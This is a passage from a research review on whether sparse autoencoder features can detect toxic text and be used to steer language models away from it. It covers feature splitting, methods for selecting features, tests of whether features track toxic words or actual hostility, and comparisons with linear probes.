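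*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) comes closest to model diffing on toxicity, though it examines neurons rather than SAE features. It compares models before and after DPO training that reduced their toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, neurons that push towards toxicity became less active, and neurons that push against it became more active. A search for toxicity features could likewise look for both increases and decreases in activation.

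Attribution would be fairly easy to try on a model that often writes toxic text, such as GPT-2. Many prompts in RealToxicityPrompts would probably yield both toxic and clean continuations, giving the pairs that attribution needs. However, a detector would have to label the continuations as toxic or clean, and its mistakes would affect which features attribution selects.

Toxic answers can be hard to collect from well-behaved chat models. If a model gives a toxic answer once in 10,000 attempts, collecting 35 would take about 350,000 attempts. Researchers could fine-tune the model on abusive replies to get more toxic answers, but they would then need a toxic dataset, and the features they found might not be the ones that caused the original model's toxic answers.

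## What if toxicity is spread over many features?

Most of the methods described so far score features one at a time and keep the highest-scoring ones. But splitting and absorption can spread toxicity over dozens of narrow features, each of which can score too low to be selected. Suppressing one of these features also leaves the rest active.

Researchers have tried summing several features, adding features similar to the top-ranked ones, and linking features across layers. All three have reduced toxicity, though often only slightly more than simpler ways of selecting features. Adding more features stops helping fairly soon.

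### How splitting and absorption mislead a ranking

Suppose a narrow SAE has one feature for insults that fires on 60% of toxic texts and 2% of clean ones, a frequency difference of 0.58. In a wider SAE, 20 features divide the same insults between them, each firing on 3% of toxic texts and 0.1% of clean ones. Together they detect as much as the single feature, but each has a difference of only 0.029. A slang feature that fires on 30% of toxic texts and 20% of clean ones has a difference of 0.10, so it ranks above all 20 insult features.

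The wider SAE may not have a general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an SAE with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation as a whole.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists and may rank first. In an example from Chanin and colleagues, the feature for words beginning with S does not fire on "short", and the feature for "short" supplies that information instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly on that word, so it contributes a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

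If a slur feature absorbed a general insult direction in the same way, the general insult feature would not fire on that slur. Ablating the general feature, or steering only when it fires, would then have no effect there. Constant steering is less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on the feature firing.

Chanin and colleagues measure splitting by testing features in combination. They train a linear probe on the SAE's features with a penalty that keeps most weights near zero, take the $k$ features with the largest weights, and train a new probe on those alone. If adding a feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that feature as another fragment. In one SAE, F1 for the letter L jumped when they added the second feature, because one feature covered lower-case "l" and the other upper-case "L".

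The same test on toxic and clean texts would estimate how many features a detector needs. It would still miss a feature for a rare slur, because that feature can't raise F1 by 0.03 on its own.

Another option is to change how SAEs are trained. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, 2025) added a training penalty meant to stop safety concepts from splitting across features, and the penalty improved steering towards refusal. But this method requires new SAEs, so it doesn't help researchers who use the open suites.

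### Steering in a wider SAE

Goyal and colleagues measured how much splitting hurts detoxification. They steered Gemma-2-2B with the best single feature from SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Toxicity was 0.062 higher with the wider SAE, on average over both layers and all steering strengths. This difference is substantial, given that steering with the narrower SAE reduced toxicity to about 0.11 at the highest strength.

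They then steered with all the toxicity features they had found in a layer of the wider SAE. If $F$ is this set and $\alpha_i$ is the amount they would subtract for feature $i$ alone, the new activation is

$$h' = h - \bar\alpha \sum_{i \in F} d_i \qquad\qquad \bar\alpha = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F}\alpha_i$$

This cut the gap between the two SAEs to 0.01 without harming fluency.

The result fits the idea that each feature holds only part of the concept, but some of the improvement may come from steering harder. The formula averages the strengths but adds up the vectors, so the combined vector gets longer as features are added. Five perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a sum of length about 2.2, and five that point the same way have a sum of length 5. A comparison with a single feature at the same total length would separate the two effects.

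### Does a longer list help?

Liu, Wang and Zou tested much larger sets of features. They scored features on pairs of toxic and polite sentences from ParaDetox, using layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B and SAEs with about 65,000 and 131,000 features. They compared four scores: the difference in mean activation, the difference in firing frequency, STA's combination of the two, and the mutual information used by SpARE.

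They combined the $k$ selected features into one steering vector:

$$v = \sum_{i \in F_{\text{polite}}} \bar a_i\, d_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in F_{\text{toxic}}} \bar a_i\, d_i$$

The first sum covers the selected features that are more active on polite text, and the second covers those more active on toxic text. The weight $\bar a_i$ is feature $i$'s average activation on whichever kind of text activates it more. Perspective rated the continuations of the difficult RealToxicityPrompts prompts, and the success rate is the share it rated non-toxic.

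As $k$ increased from 100 to 1,500, success generally rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. It did not keep rising under any of the four scores, which suggests that many lower-ranked features either don't help or reduce success.

Another test combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. In 32 such draws, some of the mixed sets beat the top 100. We should expect a few wins in 32 attempts if the features in that range are about equally useful, but the result still shows that a feature's exact rank there is a poor guide to its value for steering.

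Liu, Wang and Zou attribute this to feature splitting. They trained linear probes on the same activations and found that a few low-ranked features pointed in nearly the same direction as the probes. They interpret these features as fragments that the scores missed. This evidence is indirect, because a direction that separates toxic from polite text may not steer well. In Gemma, steering with the probe's direction raised the success rate only from 62.5% to 63.5%.

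### Adding neighbours

Their method, Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection, keeps the set at $k$ features but fills much of it with features similar to the highest-ranked ones:

1. Rank the features with any of the four scores and keep the top $2k$ as a pool.
2. Start with the highest-ranked feature and add it to a core set.
3. Find the $\beta$ features in the pool whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it, and add them to a neighbour set.
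4. Move down the ranking and repeat until the two sets together contain $k$ features.
5. Multiply each neighbour's weight in the steering vector by its highest similarity to any core feature.

With $k = 100$ and $\beta = 4$, for example, the final set would have 20 core features and 80 neighbours if no neighbours overlapped. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.3 keeps 30% of its original weight, so the core features still have a large influence.

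| Score used for the ranking | Llama-2-7B: top $k$ | Llama-2-7B: with neighbours | Gemma-2-2B: top $k$ | Gemma-2-2B: with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 80.80% | 85.30% | 73.77% | 73.79% |
| Firing frequency | 73.10% | 74.63% | 72.86% | 73.32% |
| STA | 72.27% | 74.48% | 73.66% | 74.36% |
| Mutual information | 76.55% | 77.83% | 71.27% | 75.48% |

*Detoxification success rates, averaged over five runs. Without steering, the rates were 62.79% for Llama and 62.54% for Gemma.*

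Including neighbouring features improved every average, but in Gemma the gain for mean activation was only 0.02 points. Two other gains in Gemma were below one point, and results typically varied by 0.5 to 1.5 points between runs. Only mutual information improved clearly in Gemma, by 4.2 points. In the larger Gemma 3 12B, all four gains were between 0.2 and 0.9 points.

The largest gain, 4.5 points for mean activation in Llama, is also the least reliable. Liu, Wang and Zou report that this score had unusually high success rates in Llama because the model collapsed, meaning it stopped writing meaningful text. They used only 100 features for this entry because larger sets visibly damaged the output. Its measured fluency was similar to the other methods', but gibberish can still count as a success on a toxicity detector.

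A separate test on Gemma gives better evidence that similarity matters. Neighbours beat the ordinary top $k$ by 1.0 to 1.7 points, whereas random features from the pool, used in the same places, did worse than the top $k$. Selecting ten times as many features lowered success by 1.4 to 3.3 points. The contribution of step 5 is less clear, because the reported baselines for its test on Gemma detoxification are identical to those for a different task on Llama.

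The method depends heavily on the initial ranking. Of the top five features by mean activation in Gemma, two have labels about anger and vulgar sexual language, and their neighbours include profanity features. The other three have labels about artistic creativity, differing views in relationships, and medical test results. If those labels are right, the method also adds neighbours of three irrelevant features. For example, one neighbour of the medical feature has a label about punctuation.

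The method also can't recover a fragment ranked below the top $2k$, and it could miss an absorbing feature within the pool. For example, if a slur feature resembled the general insult direction as weakly as "short" resembles "starts with S", the method would probably choose other features as neighbours first.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses features jointly. The method adds one feature at a time, picking the one expected to bring the model's firing frequencies closest to those on a target set of texts, given the features already chosen. A feature that only repeats the effect of an earlier one therefore adds little. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method beat an existing SAE method on six of seven tasks, but these tasks involved making the model ask particular kinds of question, so the benefit for toxicity is unknown.

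### Linking features across layers

Toxicity can also be spread over layers. *CircuitSteer* looks for pairs of features in successive SAE layers that become active together on toxic prompts. It uses four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

For each prompt, the method links a feature in one layer to a feature in the next if both activate above 1.5 and their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.10. It then scores each link by its frequency difference between toxic and clean prompts, as if the link were a single feature.

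The method keeps the 30 links with the highest scores. At each layer involved, it averages the decoder vectors of the linked features and subtracts a multiple of that average.

The table compares the results with those of SAE-SSV, which steers with SAE features at a single layer. Civil Comments is a collection of online comments that people have rated for toxicity.

| Test prompts and method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
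|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, *CircuitSteer* | 0.113 | 0.128 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, SAE-SSV | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| Civil Comments, *CircuitSteer* | 0.072 | 0.034 (not significant) |
| Civil Comments, SAE-SSV | no valid setting | 0.045 |

*Reduction in average Detoxify score. Each figure is for the best steering strength that met a limit on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model.*

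Steering across layers had a clear advantage in Gemma but not in Llama. Small differences are weak evidence here because the test used only 50 toxic prompts per dataset. The method also reduced toxicity in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, by 0.21 to 0.45 on RealToxicityPrompts depending on steering strength, with nearly normal perplexity.

Experiments that removed parts of the method suggest that the links matter less for reducing toxicity than for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. At a fixed strength on RealToxicityPrompts, the full method reduced toxicity in Gemma by 0.075. The reduction was larger (0.088) without the requirement for similar decoder vectors, and it was still 0.062 when a random projection replaced the trained SAE. In Llama, the random projection gave no valid result, but steering at one layer worked as well as steering at all five.

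### How many features are enough?

A few features can be enough for detection. *Qwen-Scope* reached an F1 above 0.90 in English with at most ten. A toxic comment often contains several offensive words or other cues, and a detector needs to recognise only one of them. If absorption stops a feature from firing on one slur, the feature may still fire on another insult in the same comment. A detector needs more features when it has to identify each kind of toxicity separately.

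Steering is more demanding because the model can produce toxic text in many ways. If researchers suppress a feature for one swear word, the model can use another. The number of features required varies widely. Goyal and colleagues got good results with one feature in a narrow SAE, Assogba and colleagues used tens to hundreds against jailbreaks, and Liu, Wang and Zou used at least 100.

*CircuitSteer* tests most directly how the number of features used affects toxicity. It averages the features' decoder vectors instead of summing them, so adding features doesn't automatically make the steering stronger.

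| Features | Reduction in toxicity | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.169 | 31.6 |
| 26 | 0.219 | 36.3 |
| 33 | 0.229 | 35.8 |
| 51 | 0.234 | 35.0 |
| 99 | 0.242 | 38.4 |
| 164 | 0.244 | 45.3 |

*Gemma-2-2B at a fixed steering strength.*

Increasing the set from 16 to 33 features reduced toxicity by a further 0.060. Increasing it from 33 to 164 reduced toxicity by only another 0.015 and raised perplexity by about a quarter, so a few dozen features were enough for this model and method.

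A smaller set of features can work better than a larger one if researchers choose the features by their effect on the model's output. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied how to make models follow a supplied passage instead of their memory. In two layers of Gemma-2-9B, some single features worked better than the full set selected by mutual information, and in one of these layers the best feature ranked fairly low.

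Zhang and colleagues strengthened each candidate separately and recorded which other features became more active. They kept the candidates that many others activated, then used the steering effects of those they kept to decide which layers to include. The final eight features in Gemma worked better together than any one alone, and better than the much larger sets chosen by existing methods.

This can be reconciled with the finding that similar neighbours help. A fragment of a split concept may cover cases that the other fragments miss, whereas a feature that merely activates alongside an effective one is redundant. Researchers can't tell the two apart from activation rankings, so they have to test what each feature adds to the set.

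Larger sets are also harder to check. At the rate found in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, about 38 out of 100 labels would be inadequate. Steering with each feature separately wouldn't show how the features interact, and 100 features form 4,950 pairs.

The list of features may also be a poor guide to the intervention as a whole. When *CircuitSteer* used general web text as its clean set, the old and new sets of links had only 7% of their combined links in common. Yet the new steering vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with the old ones and reduced toxicity by 0.118, compared with 0.167 originally.

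With a large enough set, the SAE makes little difference to the steering vector. If researchers include all $M$ features and weight each by its difference in mean activation, they get

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\bar f_i^{\,\text{tox}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{clean}}\right)d_i = \bar{\hat x}^{\,\text{tox}} - \bar{\hat x}^{\,\text{clean}}$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the SAE's average reconstructions for toxic and clean text. Apart from reconstruction error, this equals the difference between the model's average activations on the two, which researchers can compute without an SAE.

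Each added feature can also disturb something unrelated to toxicity. Khan and colleagues point out that steering with one feature also pushes the model along similar directions. A set of similar features can therefore push much harder in their shared direction than their individual strengths suggest. Still, *CircuitSteer* raised median perplexity on harmless prompts only from 27.5 to 30.4, so a moderate set need not do much damage.

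Researchers can choose how many features to steer by starting with the one that has the largest measured effect and adding others one at a time, keeping the total length of the steering vector fixed. They can stop when toxicity on new prompts no longer falls, or when the model gets worse at answering harmless prompts.

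## Do the features track toxicity or only toxic words?

A larger set of features covers more toxic text, but every feature in it could still respond to something that merely accompanies toxicity. Toxic and clean comments also differ in vocabulary, topic, dialect and how often they mention social groups. A contrastive score can reflect any of these differences, and adding more texts or features doesn't show which ones it reflects.

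In the most thorough test of this objection, many features selected for reasoning responded to phrases common in reasoning text. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of toxicity features, so it is uncertain how many of them track only toxic words. The answer matters more for detoxifying a model than for filtering comments.

### What else differs between toxic and clean text?

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) ran 5,000 comments from Civil Comments through Llama 3.3 70B and its SAE, then looked for pairs of features that often fire on the same comments despite having dissimilar labels. Features for offensive language often fired alongside features for race, gender and religion. With such data, a feature that responds only to a group's name can get a high contrastive score unless the clean set includes enough harmless mentions of the group.

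Ordinary toxicity classifiers learn the same associations. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in Civil Comments, then selected ten that predicted the labels. Six of the ten contained terms for demographic groups. When they edited comments to remove the patterns, two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, became less likely to predict the label associated with them. Many edits removed several patterns at once, including derogatory language, so group terms alone may have a smaller effect. Still, BERT classified about 93% of all comments correctly, but only 59% in the combination of group and label where its accuracy was lowest.

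### Reasoning features or reasoning phrases?

Ma and colleagues tested features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. Reasoning text is full of stock phrases such as "wait" and "let's break down". A feature could separate the two kinds of text by responding to these phrases alone.

They compared 1,000 reasoning passages with 1,000 web passages, each up to 64 tokens long, and took up to 100 of the highest-ranking features as candidates. They repeated this in 22 configurations, which differed in the language model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking score. Their first test, token injection, has four steps:

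1. Find the tokens and short phrases on which a candidate is most active in reasoning text.
2. Insert a few of them into web text, for example three single tokens or one three-token phrase. Try eight ways of doing this, such as putting them at the start or scattering them through the passage.
3. Compare the feature's peak activation on 500 passages with insertions and 500 without.
4. Classify the feature by the largest Cohen's d that any of the eight ways produced, using the conventional thresholds for small and large effects.

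| Language model | Candidates with at least a small effect | Candidates with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

*Ranges cover the layers and datasets tested, with candidates ranked by Cohen's d.*

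Ma and colleagues report an overall range of 45% to 90%, which covers only the 14 main configurations in the first three rows. Across all 22 configurations, the range is 43% to 96%. The highest values come from two runs on Gemma 3 4B that ranked features by AUC or by the ratio of firing frequencies, so changing the ranking score did not solve the problem.

The results vary a lot between models. Inserted tokens rarely had a large effect in Gemma-2-2B, which much of the detoxification research uses. A feature could respond to both a phrase and its meaning, so a small effect doesn't mean that the feature detects only words.

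The sizes of the activations are also mixed evidence. At one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting tokens raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A minority of features with very high activations probably accounts for much of the rise in the mean.

With 500 passages in each group, chance alone would rarely produce even a small effect. A more serious weakness is that Ma and colleagues don't describe a control with unrelated tokens. In the configuration they examined most closely, putting tokens at the start of the passage had the largest effect for about 70% of features. Putting any words there might change some activations.

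The top features also depended heavily on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for a set of maths problems and the top 100 for a set of general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. If the features had represented reasoning in general, the two lists should have overlapped more. Researchers could run the same check with two toxicity datasets from different websites.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

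A feature can pass the injection test and still respond to a writing style or a longer phrase, so Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to examine up to 20 of the remaining features in each configuration.

Gemini read passages that strongly activated a feature and guessed what pattern they shared. It then wrote five texts that had the pattern but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases that were meant to keep the reasoning but change the wording. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest reasoning example did. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if it activated the feature less than a twentieth as strongly as that example. Gemini could repeat the process for up to ten rounds, and stopped early if it had three false positives and three false negatives.

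None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any of the 117 examined in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma 2 models.

In the counterexamples, one feature that had seemed to track planning also fired on advice to hikers about what they first need to do to cross a mountain pass. Another responded to words like "separately" and "individually", including in a text about packing china. A third fired on a description of someone stocking a break room "effectively" and "thoroughly", but not on a plainly worded solution to a subtraction problem.

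This is good evidence that the features don't match reasoning exactly. It is weaker evidence about how often they fail on ordinary text, because Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample. Some of the paraphrases also seem to drop the reasoning. One only states that machine learning benefits healthcare and lists applications, so a reasoning feature shouldn't fire on it.

Ma and colleagues also strengthened three of the features in one model. Accuracy on two difficult question sets stayed the same or fell, in one case from 38% to 14%. The researchers don't treat steering as a reliable test of what a feature represents. Strengthening a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and then check its work, even if the feature represents only the word. Similarly, a drop in toxicity after subtracting a feature doesn't show that the feature represents toxicity,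 because subtracting a feature for swear words would also lower the score from a detector that is sensitive to swearing.

### Why sparsity can favour a word over a meaning

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why an SAE might keep a typical word and lose the meaning that comes with it. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that is the same in every text, such as "wait". The random vector $g$ represents everything that varies, such as the wording and the order of the steps. It is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions and has an average squared length of 1.

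The SAE has a feature for each of the $k$ directions, which are all perpendicular. It chooses the feature activations $z$ that minimise

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The columns of $W$ are the $k$ directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The solution moves each coordinate of $h$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller coordinate to zero. The cue's feature therefore has an activation of $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. For the features that represent the varied part, the theorem gives an upper limit:

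$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2\big] \le b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u} \qquad\qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $u$ is the cut-off $\lambda/2$ divided by the typical size of one coordinate, and $\phi(u) = e^{-u^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the standard normal density. The varied part has an average squared length of $b^2$, and the SAE can keep at most a share $2\phi(u)/u$ of it on average. At $u = 1$, this limit is 2 × 0.242 / 1 = 0.484.

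The table uses $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, so the cue and the varied part are equally large and the cut-off is 0.1.

| $u$ | Directions sharing the varied part | Upper limit on the share kept | Exact share kept | Share of the cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 48.4% | 15.1% | 81% |
| 2 | 400 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 81% |
| 3 | 900 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 81% |

*Shares of squared length. The exact values come from a formula in the proof.*

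With 400 directions, a typical coordinate of the varied part is only 0.05, so the SAE sets most of these coordinates to zero. The cue loses little because all its strength is in one coordinate. A swear word, like the cue, stays much the same from text to text, while people can express contempt in hundreds of ways.

A second theorem gives a similar result for TopK SAEs. With ten active features and 900 directions, the SAE could keep at most about 19% of the varied part on average.

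The model makes two strong assumptions, that the SAE already has the right directions and that the varied part has no pattern of its own. If hostile texts shared a stable direction for hostility, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as one for a swear word. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o suggests that some broader concepts have such directions. The theorem therefore explains how a feature could capture a word rather than a meaning, but only experiments can show whether this happens for toxicity.

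### Features that respond to the format of a test

The text surrounding a behaviour can also mislead a search. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) examined features that predict when a model will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. They gave two small Gemma 3 models questions from eight datasets, using three prompt templates and several answer orders.

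For each feature, they measured how much its activation depended on the letter of the correct answer, the template, the order of the answers, and the topic or other properties of the text. For the template, they first removed differences between questions, then calculated how much of the remaining variation the template explained:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar A_c - \bar A)^2}{\sum_i (A_i - \bar A)^2}$$

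Here $A_i$ is the feature's adjusted activation on prompt $i$, $\bar A_c$ is the average over the $n_c$ prompts with template $c$, and $\bar A$ is the overall average. They converted each of the four measures into a percentile among the features tested. A feature failed if it was above the 80th percentile on any measure.

They applied this test to features chosen by their adaptation of HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false answers. Of 711 features, 679 (95.5%) failed the test in every setting where the method had selected them.

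The threshold is relative, so many features would fail whatever they represented. If the four percentiles were independent, $1 - 0.8^4$, or about 59%, of all features would fail in any one setting. The HalluSAE features' failure rate of 95.5% is much higher, but comparing it with zero would exaggerate the problem. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also chose 55 features of their own that passed the test, but 26 of these had a tag for a possible artefact or a semantic pattern.

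The HalluSAE features predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.775, but randomly chosen active features reached 0.761. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a method has selected the right features.

Researchers could adapt the audit to toxicity by keeping the hostility of a text constant while varying its topic, its dialect or the group it mentions. If a feature's activation changes a lot with the group, the feature partly represents that group.

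### Six tests for a toxicity feature

Token injection has to be adapted for toxicity because the injected words can themselves make a text toxic. Adding "wait" to a recipe doesn't turn it into reasoning, but adding "you idiot" to a friendly message can turn it into an insult. Researchers therefore need non-hostile texts that contain offensive words and hostile texts that contain none.

The examples below are invented. The last column assumes that researchers want a feature for hostility on the part of the writer.

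| Test | Example | What a good feature should do |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted abuse | The referee reported that a fan had called him "a useless idiot". | Stay inactive, or fire much less than when the writer insults someone directly |
| Reclaimed term | Our queer book club meets on Tuesdays. | Stay inactive |
| Dictionary entry | Informal and offensive, a word for a stupid person: "moron". | Stay inactive |
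| Friendly swearing | Damn, you played brilliantly today! | Stay inactive |
| Neutral mention of a group | My Muslim neighbours are moving house on Friday. | Stay inactive, whichever group the sentence names |
| Hostility without offensive words | People like them will never really belong here. | Fire |

If researchers are looking for profanity instead of toxicity, the feature should fire on the friendly swearing, and perhaps on the dictionary entry too.

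Each harmless example also needs a hostile partner that contains the same key word, such as "You are a useless idiot" for the quotation. A feature that responds only to "idiot" would fire equally on both, so its AUC on these pairs would be 0.5. The context should come before the key word, because these language models process text from left to right. If a sentence begins with an insult and only later shows that it is a quotation, the feature's activation on the insult can't reflect that context.

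Quoted abuse is hard to classify because people who condemn abuse often repeat it. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes a group of posts about "vermin" that includes dehumanising texts and replies that use the same vocabulary to condemn racists. The toxic persona feature might also fail to distinguish toxic text from text that quotes it, since it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It could still be a good feature to suppress when a model writes its own answers.

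Whether a reclaimed slur is toxic may have no single correct answer. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) trained a model to predict whether a person would flag a post containing a reclaimed slur as hate speech. The model used the person's group membership more often than any other information, partly because the data repeated each post for different readers and only group membership varied between the copies. Even so, the importance of group membership differed between slurs, so a test set should include judgements from members of the group concerned.

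*SAFER* (2025), a study of SAEs in reward models, which score answers during training, includes a feature that a person described as responding to insulting or derogatory language. But the feature's examples are full of swear words, so it might respond to those whether or not they insult anyone. The friendly swearing test would help determine whether it does.

Tests of group names need hostile sentences as well as neutral ones, because neutral sentences alone cannot show whether a classifier misses toxic comments about a group. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two corrected versions of a toxicity classifier. The version that relied less on group terms was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight groups but less accurate on toxic ones. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) describes a classifier that, after its developers had tried to remove bias, appeared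 to treat group names as strong evidence that a comment was not toxic.

The last test is the hardest for a word-level feature. According to *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025), filters based on word lists are precise on overt insults but miss sarcasm, metaphor and coded language. A feature that responds only to offensive words would miss these too.

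### Has anyone run these tests on SAE features?

No published study seems to have run a full set of such tests on toxicity features. Two existing datasets would suit these tests. HateCheck contains short sentences that test hate speech detectors on cases such as quoted abuse, reclaimed slurs and harmless profanity. ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless machine-written statements about minority groups, and most of the statements have no offensive words. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests the effect of swapping identities on hate speech classifiers built from language models, not on SAE features.

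The closest evidence is indirect. Jiang and colleagues show that features for offensive language and features for social groups fire on the same comments, but not whether any one feature responds to both. Yeon and colleagues report that ordinary SAE steering often makes a model refuse harmless requests on sensitive topics, which could happen if the features track the topic instead of the harm. However, they were promoting a rival method and studied refusal, not toxicity. Some English toxicity features also work in Russian and French, so they probably respond to more than English spellings, but they could still be features for swearing in several languages.

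HateCheck has only a few thousand short sentences, so running it through a model and its SAEs would take little compute. Researchers could then report a feature's results separately for each kind of sentence, since an average could hide, for example, a complete failure on reclaimed slurs.

### Why a word-level feature can still be useful

A feature can help detect toxicity without representing it. The English classifier in *Qwen-Scope* works well with a few features that nobody had interpreted. If most toxic comments on a website contain an overt insult, features for insulting words can find most of them, and moderators can judge the context.

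Several narrow features can together cover much more than each does alone. For example, the fragments of a split insult feature can together detect what one broad feature would. Combinations can also partly account for context. A classifier could give a positive weight to an insult feature and a negative weight to a quotation-mark feature, although neither feature represents hostility. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out this kind of distributed information, and that some features may respond to both a phrase and the reasoning around it.

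Features that track the wrong thing can still be useful once researchers know what they represent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing misleading correlations in poor datasets. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to remove such a correlation, using the example of a classifier that learns to recognise professions from biased data in which the professors are men and the nurses are women. Researchers find the features most related to gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on balanced data. They could do the same with features for group names in a toxicity detector.

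This defence works better for detection than for detoxification. A moderator can check a flagged comment, but subtracting features for swear words might only make the model's wording politer, and the model could still claim that a group doesn't belong in the country.

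## Do simpler or supervised methods do as well?

Anyone with labelled toxic text can build a detector or a steering vector without an SAE. Simpler methods usually detect concepts at least as well as selected SAE features. Prompting and fine-tuning steer models towards general concepts much better than SAE features do, but the few comparisons on toxicity are closer, and some favour SAEs. The best argument for SAE features is that they can reveal things researchers had not thought to label.

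### Three alternatives

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the model's activations $x$. It learns a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$ predicts whether a text is toxic. Researchers can also try steering the model with $w$.

Difference in means needs no training. Researchers average the activations on toxic text and on clean text, then subtract:

$$v = \bar x^{\,\text{tox}} - \bar x^{\,\text{clean}}$$

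A large dot product $v \cdot x$ suggests toxicity, and subtracting a multiple of $v$ while the model runs should reduce it.

Prompting means asking a language model whether a text is toxic, or telling it to write politely. It needs no access to activations, but it depends on the model following instructions, which a jailbreak may override.

A single ReLU or JumpReLU feature is a linear classifier, because it fires when the dot product of the activation and its encoder vector passes a threshold. SAE training sets that vector without toxicity labels, and researchers can only choose from the resulting features. With plenty of clean labelled data, a linear probe should therefore match or beat any single feature on similar texts. A feature could still do better when labels are scarce or wrong, or when the texts differ from the labelled ones, if its direction matches a concept the model uses.

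### Detection on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether features have this advantage. Their 113 classification tasks included detecting toxic chat messages, hate speech and offensive language, though many tasks were unrelated to toxicity. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

For each task, the sparse autoencoder probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. All methods used only the activations at the last token of each text.

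Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They measured whether adding SAE classifiers to the available methods improved the researcher's test results. Comparing the best SAE result with the best baseline on the test data instead would have favoured whichever side had more attempts.

With up to 1,024 training texts and balanced classes, the researcher would choose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. SAEs also gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training texts or with very unbalanced classes. In a direct comparison, SAE classifiers did no better than logistic regression when the team randomly flipped up to half of the training labels.

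The features also did worse than logistic regression when the texts changed. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on sentences translated into French.

One result supports the idea that features can be less affected by bad labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single feature agreed with the language models more often than logistic regression did. Overall, the feature and logistic regression were about equally accurate. This result comes from only one dataset, but it is worth testing on toxicity because toxicity labels also contain systematic errors.

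### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected SAEs to help most when the test data differed from the training data. They reasoned that a classifier using a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The task was to detect harmful requests to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The training set had about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks added. The test set of 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

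The linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. Single features did much worse. Combinations of about five or more features nearly closed the gap on familiar data but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

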